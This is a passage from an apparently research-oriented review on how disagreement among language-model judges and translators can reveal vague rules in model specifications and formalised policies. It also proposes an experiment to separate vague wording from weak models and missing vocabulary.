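To test whether disagreement between models indicates a problem in the text, the researchers gave three judge models OpenAI's full specification and had them assess the answers of five OpenAI models. If the judges object to all five answers, the specification may be impossible to satisfy in that case. The judges objected to all five in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In one case, helping a user broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, much as a duty can conflict with a prohibition in a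 formal policy language.

The judges disagreed with each other too. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One request was for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted an answer that provided the curriculum, since nothing in it was false, while another objected that leaving out established theories made it less accurate. The specification requires accuracy but doesn't settle whether a deliberate omission violates that requirement.

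He and colleagues use disagreement among models both to find problems in rules and to improve them. They give a panel of models a rule and a conversation, and each model decides whether the conversation complies. They measure the spread of verdicts as entropy, which is zero if all the models agree and highest if the panel splits evenly. They then try two remedies from law. One rewrites the rule to reduce disagreement, as an agency does when it clarifies a statute. The other keeps the rule's wording but tells the models how to interpret it, as legal canons do for judges. On 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, both remedies significantly reduced entropy.

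Lower entropy means that the models agree more on how to interpret the rule, but their interpretation may not be the one its author intended. For example, rewriting the window rule to cover only windows more than 20% open would end the disagreement, but it would be a mistake if the carmaker wanted all the windows closed.

### A vague rule or a weak reader

Palumbo and colleagues note that a translation can fail validation because the translator made an error or because the source is ambiguous. Better instructions or a different translator can address the first problem, but the second needs a decision from the rule's author. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) groups a large model's translations by meaning and uses the spread among the groups to choose what to teach a smaller model. If the spread comes from a vague rule, teaching the smaller model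 one version would make its translations more consistent but could hide that the rule's meaning is still unsettled.

On the same 150 Texas traffic rules, the first comparison found equivalent translations for 67 rules with Claude and 92 with GPT-5.2. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from the models and is evidence of weak reading. Every repair method failed on 26 rules from the two codes in at least one setting. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute these failures to nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depend on other facts, and missing vocabulary. A careful lawyer might find many of these rules complicated but clear.

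Missing vocabulary is a separate cause of disagreement. If the formal language has no term for "denied boarding", two good translators may choose different substitutes. In the study of the airline's refund policy, ambiguous or failed translations usually meant that the formal policy needed a new or revised term.

For the model specifications, the evidence points more toward vague wording. Zhang and colleagues examined cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. But one judge objected to 48% of the answers and the other two to about 36%, so part of the disagreement may come from how strict each judge is. Nobody tested the effect of the wording more directly by clarifying the disputed passages and running the judges again.

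An experiment could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. The researchers would collect rules on which models disagree, and have each rule's author write a clarification and give the correct verdict for a set of test cases. They would then measure how the disagreement changes:

| Change | If the rule is vague | If the readers are weak | If vocabulary is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
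| Use stronger models | remains | shrinks | mostly remains |
| Add the author's clarification | disappears | mostly remains | mostly remains |
| Add the missing terms to the formal language | remains | remains | disappears |

Each model should also judge every case several times. If a model gives different answers to the same wording, some of the disagreement between models is random. People who know the field should judge the cases too. If they split in the same way as the models, the rule is probably vague, but if they agree with one another, the problem is probably in the models.

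A rear window that is 10% open is the useful test case for the window rule. Suppose ten models split evenly on whether to close it, and all ten agree once the carmaker adds "close only the windows that are more than 20% open". Then the original wording caused the split. If three of the ten still closed the window after the clarification, the carmaker would need models that are better at interpreting rules, since the added sentence could hardly be clearer.

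The PolicyBank experiment already includes part of this design. Gemini passed 1% of the variations with the original airline policy and 90% with clarifications written by people. So the written policy caused most of the failures, and the model's own limits can explain only about a tenth of the cases.

But the experiment also shows why the author has to supply the correct verdicts. Choi and colleagues found their policy gaps in tasks that four models all failed. The rule on delays clearly limits compensation to passengers who want to change or cancel, so several careful translations would probably agree on it. A test based on disagreement would therefore miss this condition, which the airline never wanted.
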